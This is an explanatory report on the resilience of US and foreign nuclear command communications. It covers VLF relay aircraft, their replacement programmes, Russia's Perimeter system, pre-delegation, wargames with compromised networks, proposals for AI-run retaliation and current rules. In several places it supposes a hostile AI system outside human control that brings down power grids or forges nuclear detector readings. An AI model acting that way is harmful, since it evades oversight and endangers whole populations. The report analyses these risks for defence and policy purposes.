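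The staff then write an emergency action message. A launch order is about 150 characters long, according to published accounts, and contains the chosen war plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the weapons. The staff send it to an E-6B, whose crew checks and relays it. Trevithick (2026), in *Navy’s New ‘Doomsday Plane’ Delayed As Watchdog Says Developmental Concerns Are Now*, quotes Navy budget documents on the radios aboard TACAMO aircraft, which cover almost every band from very low frequency to the extremely high frequencies used by protected satellites. Sending the message on more bands improves the chance that at least one copy gets through. The E-4B also has a very-low-frequency transmitter, so it could broadcast to submarines directly.

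To reach a submerged submarine, the E-6B's crew reels out the long wire and flies in a tight circle. The submarine deploys its own antenna, either a buoy or a long buoyant wire that floats near the surface while the hull stays deeper. Its receiver decrypts the signal and passes the message to the radio room.

The checks on board a submarine resemble those in a missile launch centre but involve more people. In published accounts, the captain and the second-in-command must both agree that the order is authentic. The message also supplies the combination to a safe holding a key the captain needs to fire. Other crew members must prepare the missiles and work the trigger. A captain therefore cannot launch alone, and an intruder who broadcast on the right frequency would still need valid codes.

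A submarine's crew has no authority to fire unless a valid message arrives, so losing the radio link leaves the missiles in their tubes. A system that launched automatically when it lost contact might fire them. But like the officers in the launch centres, the crew sees none of the evidence behind an order.

### Why the Navy uses very low frequencies

Seawater conducts electricity. A radio wave that enters it drives currents in the water, and those currents drain the wave's energy. The field falls by a factor of e, about 2.72, over a distance that engineers call the skin depth:

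δ = √(2 / (ωμσ))

Here ω is 2π times the frequency, μ is the magnetic permeability of the water (4π × 10⁻⁷ henries per metre, practically the same as in a vacuum) and σ is its conductivity, about 4 siemens per metre for typical seawater. At 20 kilohertz, ω is about 126,000 per second and the skin depth is about 1.8 metres. The signal falls by a factor of e, or 8.7 decibels, over each skin depth, so it loses roughly 5 decibels per metre.

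Skin depth is inversely proportional to the square root of the frequency. Some military satellites use 300 megahertz, which is 15,000 times the frequency of the 20-kilohertz signal. At 300 megahertz, the skin depth is about 1/122 as large, or 1.5 centimetres.

| Frequency | Skin depth in seawater | Loss per metre (decibels) | Military use |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 76 hertz | 29 metres | 0.3 | US shore transmitters, closed in 2004 |
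| 20 kilohertz | 1.8 metres | 5 | TACAMO aircraft and shore stations |
| 3 megahertz | 15 centimetres | 60 | Shortwave radio |
| 300 megahertz | 1.5 centimetres | 600 | Some satellite links |

Even a 20-kilohertz signal does not reach far below the surface. An antenna 5 metres down loses about 25 decibels, which leaves roughly a seventeenth of the field that entered the water. At 20 metres the loss is about 100 decibels, or a factor of 100,000. At 100 metres it would be about 500 decibels, more than any transmitter could make up for. A deep submarine therefore has to float an antenna up towards the surface, and towing it limits how fast and how deep the submarine can go.

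The 76-hertz signal in the table could reach a submarine at its normal depth. But the Navy needed enormous fixed antennas in Wisconsin and Michigan to produce it, and an enemy could have destroyed them early in a nuclear war. Very low frequency signals don't reach as deep, but an aircraft can carry the equipment to transmit them.

Its waves, which are 15 kilometres long at 20 kilohertz, also travel thousands of kilometres, guided between the ground and the lower edge of the ionosphere (the electrically charged upper atmosphere). The Department of Defense expects such signals to get through the radio interference that nuclear explosions cause.

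An antenna radiates well when it is about half a wavelength long, which at 20 kilohertz is 7.5 kilometres, so the aircraft trails a five-mile wire. The wire should hang as close to vertical as possible, because vertically polarised waves travel best between the ground and the ionosphere. It would stream out almost horizontally behind an aircraft flying straight and level, so the aircraft circles tightly. The far end of the wire then slows down and sinks towards the middle of the circle, steadied by a small drogue. The TACAMO transmitters of 1971 had a power of 200 kilowatts, and the present figure is secret.

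### A slow link in one direction

The drawback of very low frequency is a low data rate. Claude Shannon's formula gives the highest rate at which a noisy channel can carry information without error:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the rate in bits per second, B is the width of the channel in hertz, and S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power. The channel is narrow because a long antenna works well only close to the frequency it is tuned to. For example, a channel 100 hertz wide with a signal no stronger than the noise can carry at most 100 bits per second. At that rate, a message of 150 characters, at six bits each, would take nine seconds, and a one-megabyte photograph would take 22 hours.

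This is enough for the link's intended purpose, because a president can order a prepared plan in 150 characters. But the link cannot carry the satellite images that would explain the order, and a staff could not use it to run a conventional war, which takes thousands of instructions a day about fuel, targets and repairs.

The link is also one-way. Lightning around the world fills these frequencies with noise, but a small, inefficient receiving antenna weakens the noise about as much as the signal, so a submarine can listen with a modest wire. To transmit, it would need an antenna like the aircraft's and a lot of power, and any transmission might reveal its position.

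The E-6B's crew therefore repeats a message without knowing whether anyone has received it. The president could send an order to cancel, but would not know whether it had arrived before the launch. A submarine captain puzzled by an authentic order has no safe way to ask about it. This route preserves the ability to order a launch better than the ability to stop one.

### The other routes

CSIS's *Resilient Communications for Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* describes how the system sends orders along several kinds of path at once, so that no single failure blocks every path. Some of these paths depend on much more ground infrastructure than others.

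| Route | What it needs on the ground | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Landlines | Cables, switching equipment and power along the whole route | Cannot reach a submarine at sea |
| Shore stations at very low frequency | Masts up to about 300 metres tall, around a megawatt of power, and a link to whoever writes the order | Fixed sites that an enemy can find |
| Shortwave radio | A transmitting station | Depends on the ionosphere, which nuclear explosions disturb |
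| Protected satellites | A terminal at each end and controllers to look after the satellites | A submarine must raise an antenna above the water |
| Relay aircraft | Runways, fuel, crews and mechanics | Limited time in the air |

The shore stations, such as those at Cutler in Maine and Jim Creek in Washington state, do the same job as the E-6B with far more power. The Department of Defense designed the protected satellites, a constellation called Advanced Extremely High Frequency (AEHF), to resist jamming and to work through electromagnetic pulse and the signal flickering that nuclear explosions cause in the upper atmosphere. AEHF satellites can pass messages to one another, so a call from an aircraft over Nebraska can reach a ship in the Pacific without going through a ground station.

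A nuclear war might destroy the shore stations within an hour. If civilian AI systems failed and brought down the power grid, the stations would be undamaged and could run on generators until their fuel ran out, and the satellites would still be in orbit. The relay aircraft would then be a third or fourth option rather than the only one left. For this one task, passing short orders to nuclear forces, the United States has considerably more spare capacity in a civilian breakdown than in the war its planners had in mind.

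The landlines are the most exposed links. CSIS describes them as copper wire near the ends of the network and optical fibre at the hubs where telecommunications lines meet. These hubs are the parts most likely to share buildings and power with the public network. The Department of Defense distinguishes between an everyday system, which uses many such links, and a "thin-line", which is the only part that must connect the president and senior commanders under any conditions.

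Having several routes helps much less against a mistaken order, since every route would carry the same mistake. Shared equipment could also cause several systems to fail at once. The Department of Defense plans to put a common very-low-frequency receiver into command aircraft, bombers, tankers and missile launch centres. This should simplify training and repairs, but a flaw in the receiver's design could affect all of them.

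### How long the aircraft could keep going

In peacetime these aircraft are mostly on the ground. The Navy kept a TACAMO aircraft in the air around the clock for decades but stopped in 1991, and crews now wait on alert at airfields and fly at irregular times. They would have minutes to get away in a surprise nuclear attack, but probably hours or days in a spreading failure of civilian networks.

The E-4B can fly for 12 hours without refuelling, according to the Air Force. Tankers can extend a flight to several days, and the usual public figure for the E-6B is about 72 hours, after which engine oil and crew fatigue become limits. But the tankers need runways, fuel and crews of their own, so an E-6B in flight is protected from failures on the ground for only part of a day before it depends on its bases.

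If each aircraft spends 10 hours of every 24 on station and needs the rest for travel, servicing and a change of crew, covering one station continuously takes 2.4 aircraft. Covering two stations, one for each ocean, takes five. If half of the Navy's 16 E-6Bs were fit to fly, three would be spare. These assumptions are only illustrative, but they suggest that the fleet could maintain cover for some days, and that fewer aircraft would then be able to fly as parts wore out.

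Spare parts for these aircraft are already a problem. Boeing stopped making 707s in 1991. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *E-4 National Airborne Operations Center*, the E-4B has also become harder to maintain because airlines have retired their early 747s. When airlines flew these models, the military could draw on a large civilian market for parts and repairs. That market is shrinking even without a crisis, and stored fuel and hardened buildings can't replace it.

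The Navy has also had to use operational E-6Bs for training, which adds to their wear. It planned to convert a retired British 707 into a trainer but abandoned this in 2025. Its pilots now practise on a contractor-owned Boeing 737, as Trevithick reported.

### The E-130J

The Department of Defense once listed a single programme to replace both aircraft but has since divided the work. The Navy's new relay aircraft, the E-130J, is a converted C-130J-30 Hercules, a four-engined propeller transport. The War Zone's *Navy ‘Doomsday Plane’ Fleet To Almost Double In Size With New E-130Js* (2026) gives the planned fleet as 31, with six test aircraft and 25 production aircraft. The figures come from an April 2026 Pentagon report, which put the average cost at $733 million per aircraft including development, or about $22.7 billion in total.

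Lockheed Martin delivered the first airframe on 15 October 2026. It is still an ordinary transport aircraft. Northrop Grumman will now install the mission equipment, and Collins Aerospace will supply the very-low-frequency radio (Seapower, *Navy accepts first C-130J-30 for next-generation TACAMO fleet*, 2026).

On 25 November the Navy awarded Northrop Grumman another $1.13 billion (Aviation Week, *Northrop Grumman Gets $1.1B Tacamo Deal*, 2026). The money pays for three test aircraft and initial spare parts (Singsit, *Northrop Grumman wins $1.1bn US Navy contract for E-130J test aircraft*, 2026). The original December 2024 contract covered three development aircraft, with options for three more test aircraft and up to six from the first production batch, according to NAVAIR, the Navy's aviation command. All six test aircraft therefore now appear to be under contract.

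Trevithick reports that the E-130J's critical design review, when engineers settle the detailed design, is due at the end of 2027, and the decision to begin limited production in April 2029. Operational testing will not start before June 2033, and the date for first operational use is secret. The Navy intends to retire E-6Bs only as E-130Js arrive, so until then it will rely on a fleet that entered service in 1989.

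GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), an audit for Congress, found that the production decision had slipped by about a year. The existing mission equipment is too heavy for the smaller airframe, and contractors are working to make it lighter. An independent review had anticipated this in September 2024, three months before the Navy signed the contract. The programme office told the auditors it was still on track to replace the TACAMO fleet and was following the Pentagon's guidance on faster development. The auditors replied that the office had given them no documents to support this.

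GAO warned in 2025 that the C-130J might not be available for missions as often as the Navy requires. The Pentagon's April 2026 report also lists availability as a risk, but the details are classified.

The C-130J can also use many more airfields than the E-6B, including short and rough ones. Lockheed Martin still makes it, and the American forces have many mechanics and pilots who know it. But it flies lower and more slowly, so its line-of-sight radios have a shorter range and it takes longer to reach its station. In a long civilian breakdown, working airfields and spare parts would probably limit the mission more than speed would, so the C-130J looks like the better aircraft. The faster E-6B would have the advantage if there were only a few minutes' warning of a missile attack.

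GAO also criticized the Navy for assuming that a design using "legacy technologies" will work well for decades, according to The War Zone's *Choice Of C-130 For New Navy ‘Doomsday Plane’ Questioned In Watchdog Report*. The criticism is reasonable when it comes to spare parts, since old components go out of production. But old equipment has some advantage in resisting a hostile AI system. The Department of Defense acknowledges that older nuclear communications had little exposure to cyberattack because they were isolated from the internet, and it expects the risk to grow as modern equipment replaces them.

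### The E-4C and the airborne launch mission

The Air Force's new command post, the E-4C, is a later model of the 747. Sierra Nevada Corporation won a $13 billion contract for it in April 2024 and bought five used airliners from Korean Air. The first test flight took place on 7 August 2025. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that flight and ground tests will continue through 2026 before the company installs the mission equipment, and that deliveries will run until 2036.

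According to the same magazine, the E-4B airframes will reach the end of their useful life in about 2033, three years before the last E-4C is due. The Air Force could cover the gap if the first E-4Cs arrive early enough, or if it extends the life of the E-4Bs. It seems to be keeping the second option open, because in June 2026 it signed a contract to support the E-4B's communications until June 2037 (Bennet, 2026, *USAF Grants Strategic Mission Systems Potential $984M E-4B Aircraft Sustainment Contract*).

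Used airliners can also need structural repairs. DC Newsroom's *Stringer cracks found in replacement E-4C Doomsday Planes* (2026), a blog post, reported a $26.3 million contract change in January 2026 for such repairs to one of the planes. Stringers are the long stiffeners under an aircraft's skin. The sum is small compared with the whole contract and does not by itself suggest a serious delay. GAO's 2026 assessment has a chapter on the E-130J but none on the E-4C, so the E-4C's published schedule has not had the same outside scrutiny.

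The Air Force is considering replacing its four E-4Bs with six to eight E-4Cs, according to FLYING's *U.S. Air Force May Expand E-4C Order*. With only four aircraft, one of them always on alert, one long repair removes a quarter of the fleet.

Besides relaying orders, an E-6B can serve as an airborne command post, a mission known as Looking Glass. Its crew can launch Minuteman missiles by radio if the underground centres cannot. The E-4B lacks this ability, and the E-130J will not have it. The Air Force has taken the mission back from the Navy but has not decided how to replace the E-6B in this role. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Starting to Ramp Up Development of New NC3 Aircraft* reports that the service may buy a separate aircraft or add the equipment to the E-4C. Until the replacement is flying, the missile force depends on ageing E-6Bs for its airborne backup.

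### Commercial software, networks and suppliers

Commercial companies supply the aircraft and much of their upkeep. The contract that Bennet describes is worth up to $984 million and went to a joint venture of three small firms. They maintain specialised software for the E-4B's communications, handle cybersecurity and send representatives to work with the crews. If those firms stopped functioning, the aircraft could presumably still fly with the software they had. The effects would appear over months, as faults went unrepaired.

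Networks bring a more immediate risk. According to the Department of Defense, nuclear command uses commercial satellites among other means, and modern systems must be able to work on "internet-like networks". The equipment will therefore use widely known protocols, which many more people, and AI systems, know how to attack. Such a network can still be entirely private, so launch orders need not cross the public internet. Neither the department's chapter nor GAO's review of the E-130J mentions a commercial cloud service in the path of an order, which is mildly reassuring, though much of the design is secret.

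Software for the E-130J will cost an estimated $689 million, about 3 per cent of the programme. GAO reports that the contractor is identifying existing software to reuse. Reuse saves time and can bring in code with a long record of working properly, but it can also bring existing flaws into the aircraft or put the same flaw in several systems. GAO also reports that the Navy plans two assessments of how well the aircraft would survive a cyberattack, one before each main design review.

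A relay aircraft can fly away from a blackout, but it still depends on its onboard software. If a supplier used a civilian AI model to write or check that code, a fault in the model could have left errors in it before take-off, and the crew's preparations for losing the grid would not remove them. The Pentagon's April report describes strict supply-chain controls and, as The War Zone quotes it, a "zero-tolerance posture for foreign exploitation" of the E-130J. Such controls defend against foreign spies and saboteurs, but they would not necessarily catch an honest mistake by a trusted American supplier.

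## Russia's Perimeter and the automation of surviving command

If nuclear forces can fire only on a valid order, an enemy could prevent retaliation by killing or cutting off everyone authorized to give one. Soviet planners feared an American attack of this kind, and in the 1970s they began work on Perimeter, a system for sending a launch order after the leadership was gone. Western writers often call it the Dead Hand. It entered service in 1985, and Russian officers have said it still works.

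Perimeter's designers meant it to work during a nuclear war. Whether it is under human control depends on how much of the decision to launch people make beforehand and how much they leave to someone at the end.

### From activation to launch

In a crisis, the Russian president, as supreme commander, can authorise a command centre in advance to retaliate without a further order. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book edited by the arms-control researcher Pavel Podvig, gives two more conditions. Equipment must confirm that the centre has lost contact with the president, and detectors must register nuclear explosions on national territory. The detectors apparently pick up ground tremors and other effects of an explosion. If all three conditions hold, the centre can launch using its own codes.

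Perimeter can send the launch order by command rocket, a missile with a radio transmitter in place of a warhead. The rockets fly over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes, broadcasting the order and the codes that unlock the weapons. Missiles in silos can launch on this signal without any action by their crews. Submarines and bombers can probably receive it too.

The United States also had command rockets, mounted on Minuteman missiles, until 1991. They broadcast a message to crews, who still had to check it and carry it out. Perimeter can bypass the local crews, so it apparently lacks an arrangement like Minuteman's, in which one launch centre can cancel another's command.

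*Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), a newspaper article by a former American launch officer, describes the Soviet military's test of the chain on 13 November 1984. The General Staff, the highest military body, sent a message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station near Moscow. The station sent the launch order to a rocket at a test site. The rocket took off and relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a target area on the Kamchatka peninsula. American intelligence tracked both launches, which were 40 minutes apart and looked like an ordinary test.

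Soviet procedures also restrained the leader. According to the chapter in Podvig's book, the supreme commander could issue a launch order only after the early-warning system had reported an attack. To strike first, the supreme commander and the defence minister would have had to order staff to generate that report manually. The Soviet leader therefore could not order a first strike alone, whereas an American president can do so without anyone's agreement.

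### How automatic it is

Blair wrote that Perimeter could launch thousands of warheads automatically if the top commanders were dead or out of action. He had interviewed Russians who designed and operated it, and American officials had confirmed important details. But even in his account, a small team had to be present to carry out certain procedures.

Valery Yarynich, a retired missile-force colonel who had worked on Perimeter, described a much larger role for that team. He said the equipment confirmed that the conditions were met and then passed launch authority to duty officers in a deep bunker, who had to decide whether to launch the rockets. David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009), which draws on interviews with Yarynich and other veterans, gives a similar account. It also raises the possibility that an officer in the bunker, feeling the explosions above, might refuse.

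The designers did consider a fully automatic version. Under the original plan, as Podvig's book describes it, leaders could activate the system at the first signs of attack. The rockets would then launch after a set time unless someone sent an order to stop, so the leaders could cancel the launch after a false alarm. The Soviet military rejected the plan because the process might be impossible to stop. A broken cable could also have blocked the stop order while the leaders were still alive.

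The accounts are less independent than they look. The chapter in Podvig's book warns that there is almost no information about the Russian command system and relies mainly on Blair, Yarynich and one other analyst. Yarynich was also an important source for Hoffman and for a 2009 article in *Wired* that brought Perimeter to a wide audience. The evidence for a human crew therefore comes largely from a few former insiders. They knew the system well, and their account of the rejected automatic version is specific enough to be credible.

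Much of the rest is guesswork, including the bunker's location, the detectors' thresholds and how long the equipment waits. It is unclear whether the duty officers can decide for themselves whether to launch or have standing orders to do so once the conditions hold. Under standing orders, they could stop a mistaken launch only by disobeying.

Popular accounts still differ on whether Perimeter relies on a human crew to launch. Andersen's 2023 Atlantic article, *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, described a machine that would launch all the remaining missiles by itself. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) described one that would pass launch authority to a lower-level official. The second account fits the insiders' testimony better.

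There is little public information about Perimeter's current state. Andersen reported that the commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was on "combat duty", and that a former leader of the force said in 2018 that it had "even been improved". Russian officers have an interest in convincing adversaries that retaliation is certain. Neither statement shows whether the improvements changed the crew's role.

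A failure of civilian AI would probably not trigger Perimeter by itself. If AI systems brought down Russia's power grid and telephone networks and cut a command centre off from the president, the equipment would register the lost contact, but the detectors would record no explosions. In peacetime, the president would also have had no reason to authorise retaliation in advance. A hostile AI system that could forge the detector readings would still lack that authorisation.

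The risk would be much greater if the failure came during a confrontation between nuclear powers, when the president might already have given advance authorization. The bunker crew would then be the last safeguard, and they would have the forged readings in front of them and no superior to consult.

### Letters of last resort and pre-delegation

Britain has the same problem with a much smaller force. Each new prime minister writes letters by hand to the captains of the country's four missile submarines, with instructions to follow if a nuclear attack has destroyed the government. The letters stay locked in safes on board, and officials destroy them unopened when the prime minister leaves office. According to published accounts, the prime minister can tell the captains to retaliate, not to retaliate, to use their own judgement, or to place their submarines under an ally's command.

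A captain must first conclude that the government is gone. The procedure is secret, but the historian Peter Hennessy reported that one check is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. If so, a civilian blackout could produce one of the signs of national destruction. That sign alone should not mislead a captain who is still receiving the navy's own broadcasts, which come from stations with backup power. But British submarines can fire without a code from ashore, so the lack of one would not stop a captain and crew who reached the wrong conclusion.

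For decades the United States relied on pre-delegation, which gives subordinates advance authority to act if leaders are dead or cut off. Declassified documents show that President Eisenhower approved such instructions in the late 1950s. According to Blair, the arrangements lasted until at least the mid-1980s. Commanders could order retaliation if they had lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. These conditions are nearly the same as Perimeter's.

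Blair also wrote that the American military held all the codes it needed for an all-out attack, although many people believed that only the president could supply them. He presumed in 1993 that pre-delegation was still in effect and urged the president to revoke it. Whether any pre-delegation remains in effect is secret.

The following comparison includes the fully automatic launch that the Soviet military rejected.

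| Arrangement | Ordering a launch once leaders are gone | Withholding a launch | Knowing enough to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter, as insiders described it | A bunker crew can launch surviving missiles across the country | The leader can withhold authorisation and the bunker crew can refuse, but silo crews may have no say | The crew knows that contact is lost and what the detectors show |
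| Letters of last resort | A captain can fire one submarine's missiles | The letter may forbid firing, and the captain or crew can refuse | The prime minister wrote without knowing the circumstances, and the captain may have little news from home |
| Pre-delegation | A senior commander can order a wider attack through surviving links | The commander can refuse, but more people have the power to start a war | The commander may still have staff, radar reports and contact with other headquarters |
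| Fully automatic launch | Software sends the order | Someone must switch it off or get a stop order through in time | No person assesses the attack |

Pre-delegation leaves the most room for informed judgement after an attack, because a general with a working headquarters can ask questions that a submarine captain cannot. It is also the riskiest option before an attack, since each extra person with launch authority might use it by mistake. The British letters spread authority too, but a prime minister can use them to forbid retaliation without an enemy finding out.

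All three human arrangements preserve the ability to order a launch better than the ability to know whether it is justified. The people who take over may be able to fire within minutes, but it could take them days to find out what happened.

### Wargames with a compromised command network

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, tested how people respond when they cannot trust their nuclear command network. They ran a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams, mostly in person at universities, military colleges and other institutions in several countries. About 71 per cent of the players were American, about 16 per cent had nuclear expertise, and 18 per cent were students or early in their careers.

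Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of an imaginary nuclear state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first of two scenarios, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region and claimed the territory. In the second, it invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered striking first. The teams wrote a plan for each scenario, choosing from 16 possible actions and explaining their strategy, but no opposing team responded.

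The researchers randomly gave the teams different cyber capabilities and weaknesses. Some had an exploit, a cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons. Others learned that the neighbour had such a weapon against them. A third group was in both positions, and a control group was in neither.

| Team's situation | Nuclear alert in the first scenario | Nuclear use in the second scenario |
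|---|---:|---:|
| Had an exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Had an exploit and was vulnerable | 38% | 11% |
| Was vulnerable only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and 9 per cent of teams did in the second. Every team that used them had an exploit. Teams with a vulnerability but no exploit never struck first, and many of their players said the vulnerability made them more cautious. In these games, overconfidence in a cyber weapon was therefore more dangerous than fear of one.

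The vulnerable teams created a different danger. Many decided to hand launch authority to lower commanders, or even automate it, so that they could still retaliate if the network failed. One team planned to "emphasize dead hand orders" to its nuclear forces. Another would have ordered lower-level commanders to retaliate after either a nuclear attack or a successful cyberattack on the command network, and would have told the enemy so.

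That plan drops the requirement for signs of nuclear explosions, a safeguard in both Perimeter and American pre-delegation. A commander could therefore start a nuclear war because malicious software had disabled a network. If the software came from an AI system outside anyone's control, the missiles would probably be aimed at a country that had nothing to do with the attack.

The published paper does not give the number of teams that delegated or automated, so there is no rate to apply to real governments. Andersen, who interviewed Schneider, reported that players chose automation with "surprising regularity", but their instructions were usually vague about how it would work. No team had to build such a system during the crisis or face the consequences of using it.

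Schneider and colleagues also deliberately made the cyber weapon powerful. They noted that it would probably work that well only against a highly centralised command network with few backups. The American network has several independent routes to its forces, so an American president might feel less pressure than the players did. The games are good evidence that the temptation to automate exists, but weak evidence of how often leaders would give in to it.

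The researchers recommended fewer central hubs and more alternative paths to reduce the fear of being cut off. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider's 2026 follow-up, argues that highly centralised command hubs can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation, while complex and entangled networks raise the risk of accidental escalation. Backup links may therefore help only if the network stays simple enough to understand. One player in the original games wanted to go back to analogue equipment.

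### The proposal for an American dead hand

*America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, by the nuclear deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019), is the best-known case for an American automatic system. It starts from the shrinking time a president would have to respond to an attack. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive. Land-based missiles cut this to about 30 minutes and submarine missiles to about 15. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might leave six minutes between launch and impact. Stealthy cruise missiles might arrive with even less warning.

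Lowther and McGiffin argued that nuclear threats would no longer deter an enemy that believed it could destroy the American command system before a president responded. They considered three traditional remedies and thought each had serious drawbacks. The United States could build forces better able to survive a surprise attack, adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence indicated an imminent attack, or place missiles close to its enemies to push them towards arms control.

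Their fourth option was an AI system that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had approved in advance, and direct the forces. They acknowledged that this would go well beyond Perimeter, because the software would assess the attack and pick the response. They also acknowledged that AI often fails and cannot learn nuclear war through repeated practice, the way a program learns the board game Go. They mainly demanded some answer to the loss of decision time, and did not insist on this one.

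The proposal drew immediate criticism. In *Strangelove redux*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Field (2019) noted its "eerie similarities" to the Soviet system. Andersen reported that General John Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's AI centre, called himself one of the military's strongest supporters of AI but said nuclear command "is the one area I pause".

A short warning time does not usually prevent retaliation, which weakens the case for the proposal. Submarines at sea would probably survive even if an enemy destroyed Washington in six minutes. The United States would still need a living person with authority to order retaliation and a way to transmit the order. Successors at dispersed sites can give the order and relay aircraft can transmit it, without software making the decision. Lowther and McGiffin could reply that confusion after an attack might stop those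 successors from acting, but a delay of some hours would matter much less for submarines than for missiles in silos.

The risk of error is a more basic objection. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that an automatic system could malfunction in the same way or be hacked. If it used machine learning, even its operators might not understand how it reached a decision. AI has improved a lot since 2019, which weakens the objection that software could not follow a complicated attack, but a more capable system can still reach the wrong conclusion from forged data.

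A government might also automate to make its threats more credible, regardless of warning time. Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed over 100 British members of parliament and over 1,000 members of the public about an imagined Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, Russia threatened a nuclear attack if NATO intervened, and some respondents read that an automatic system would carry it out. Members of the public who read this were over 13 percentage points more likely to believe the threat than those who did not, and members of parliament who read it were 9 points more likely to support backing down.

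These effects are modest, and on average the members of parliament did not find the automated threat more believable. Still, the effects suggest that a state could gain something by automating its threats or pretending to.

The AI Frontiers commentary *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that any such handover is very unlikely because political leaders trust their own judgement too much to give up the most important decision of their lives, and authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. This is persuasive for ordinary times, but less so for a leader who expects to be dead or cut off when the decision comes. The Soviet military designed a system for automatic launch before rejecting the idea.

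### The rules in late 2026

The American rule is Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025. President Biden signed the act on 23 December 2024, according to Arms Control Association's *Defense Policy Bill Sets Stage for Nuclear Expansion*. The section makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including checks that orders are authentic and the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President", as quoted in Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*.

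This policy is weaker than a ban. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in a database of AI laws, gives the policy's official title as a "Sense of Congress", a form lawmakers normally use to express an opinion. The policy also uses the words "should not" and sets no penalty. A future administration that wanted an automatic system would face political resistance and need money from Congress, but it would not have to break a criminal law.

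The rule also does more to ensure that humans carry out a launch than that they are correctly informed, since a launch crew obeying a misled president would satisfy it. Governments use AI for analysis and advice, where an error could influence the president well before any order reached a crew.

In November 2024 Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they signed no treaty and set up no inspections. This understanding and Section 1638 both appear to remain in place. AI Frontiers cited both in June 2026 as current barriers to automation, and in August Schwartz and Horowitz called the understanding with China an informal agreement.

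Presidents Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). It concerns military decisions in general, whereas the 2024 statement covered only nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither government had explained how it would work, and the 2024 wording is still clearer for nuclear weapons.

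Russia is not a party to either understanding, although it has the system that comes closest to automatic launch. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, New START, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that nuclear powers may still find it easier to agree on AI in nuclear systems than on other nuclear questions.

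Schwartz and Horowitz want a binding ban on automatic launch that includes more nuclear powers, and they want each country to write the ban into its own law as well. They concede that compliance might be impossible to verify, since states are very unlikely to share their launch systems' source code.

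## Military-owned fuel, ships and ammunition plants

Moving an armoured division takes thousands of tonnes of fuel, food and ammunition, while sending a launch order takes a crew, a radio and about 150 characters. The United States keeps its own fuel depots, cargo ships and ammunition plants so it does not depend entirely on companies for these supplies. Ownership gives the armed forces first claim on what a depot holds, but companies still refine the fuel, find crews for the ships and run many of the plants.

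### Calculating endurance

For each thing that a unit cannot do without, divide the usable stock by daily use. The smallest answer is the endurance of the whole:

E = min(S₁/d₁, S₂/d₂, …, Sₙ/dₙ)

Each S is the usable stock of one necessity, and each d is the amount of it the unit uses in a day. An invented radio station shows how this works.

| Necessity | Usable stock | Daily use | Days |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
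| Fuel | 14,000 gallons | 1,000 gallons | 14 |
| Generator oil | 20 gallons | 2 gallons | 10 |
| Water | 60,000 gallons | 2,000 gallons | 30 |
| Crew relief | 7 days of duty | 1 day | 7 |

The station can run for only seven days because its operators must then be replaced. Doubling the fuel would not extend that time. Bringing in a second crew before the gates closed would remove the seven-day limit, though twice as many people would use twice as much water, cutting that supply to 15 days. The station could then run for ten days before it ran out of generator oil, and a few extra drums would cheaply extend that limit.

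Civilian failures are often partial, and reduced deliveries can make a stock last much longer. If the amount that still arrives each day, r, is less than daily use, d, the stock S lasts S/(d − r) days. The station's 14 days of fuel would last 35 days if trucks still brought 600 gallons a day. Cutting consumption by 600 gallons a day instead would have the same effect.

Usable fuel can also be much less than official capacity. Pumps cannot draw the last of it from a tank, stored diesel deteriorates, and a tank under repair may hold nothing.

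### Red Hill

Before the Second World War, the US Navy stored its fuel at Pearl Harbor in above-ground tanks that bombers could easily hit. In December 1940, a year before the Japanese attack, workers began digging a replacement inside Red Hill, a volcanic ridge a few miles from the harbour. By 1943 they had built 20 steel-lined tanks, each about 250 feet (76 metres) tall and able to hold 12.5 million US gallons, for a total capacity of 250 million gallons.

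The ridge at Red Hill is higher than the harbour, so fuel could flow down to the harbour without pumps. This made Red Hill unusually self-sufficient in supplying fuel. Filling it was harder because it required refineries, ships to bring much of the fuel to the island, and pumps to push it uphill.

The rock protected the tanks from bombs, but it did not protect the aquifer about 100 feet below, which supplied drinking water to the island, from leaks. A tank leaked about 27,000 gallons in 2014. Navy officials called the leak a fluke and maintained that the depot was in fine shape, according to Civil Beat's *Final shipment of fuel from Red Hill tanks leaves Hawaii* (2023).

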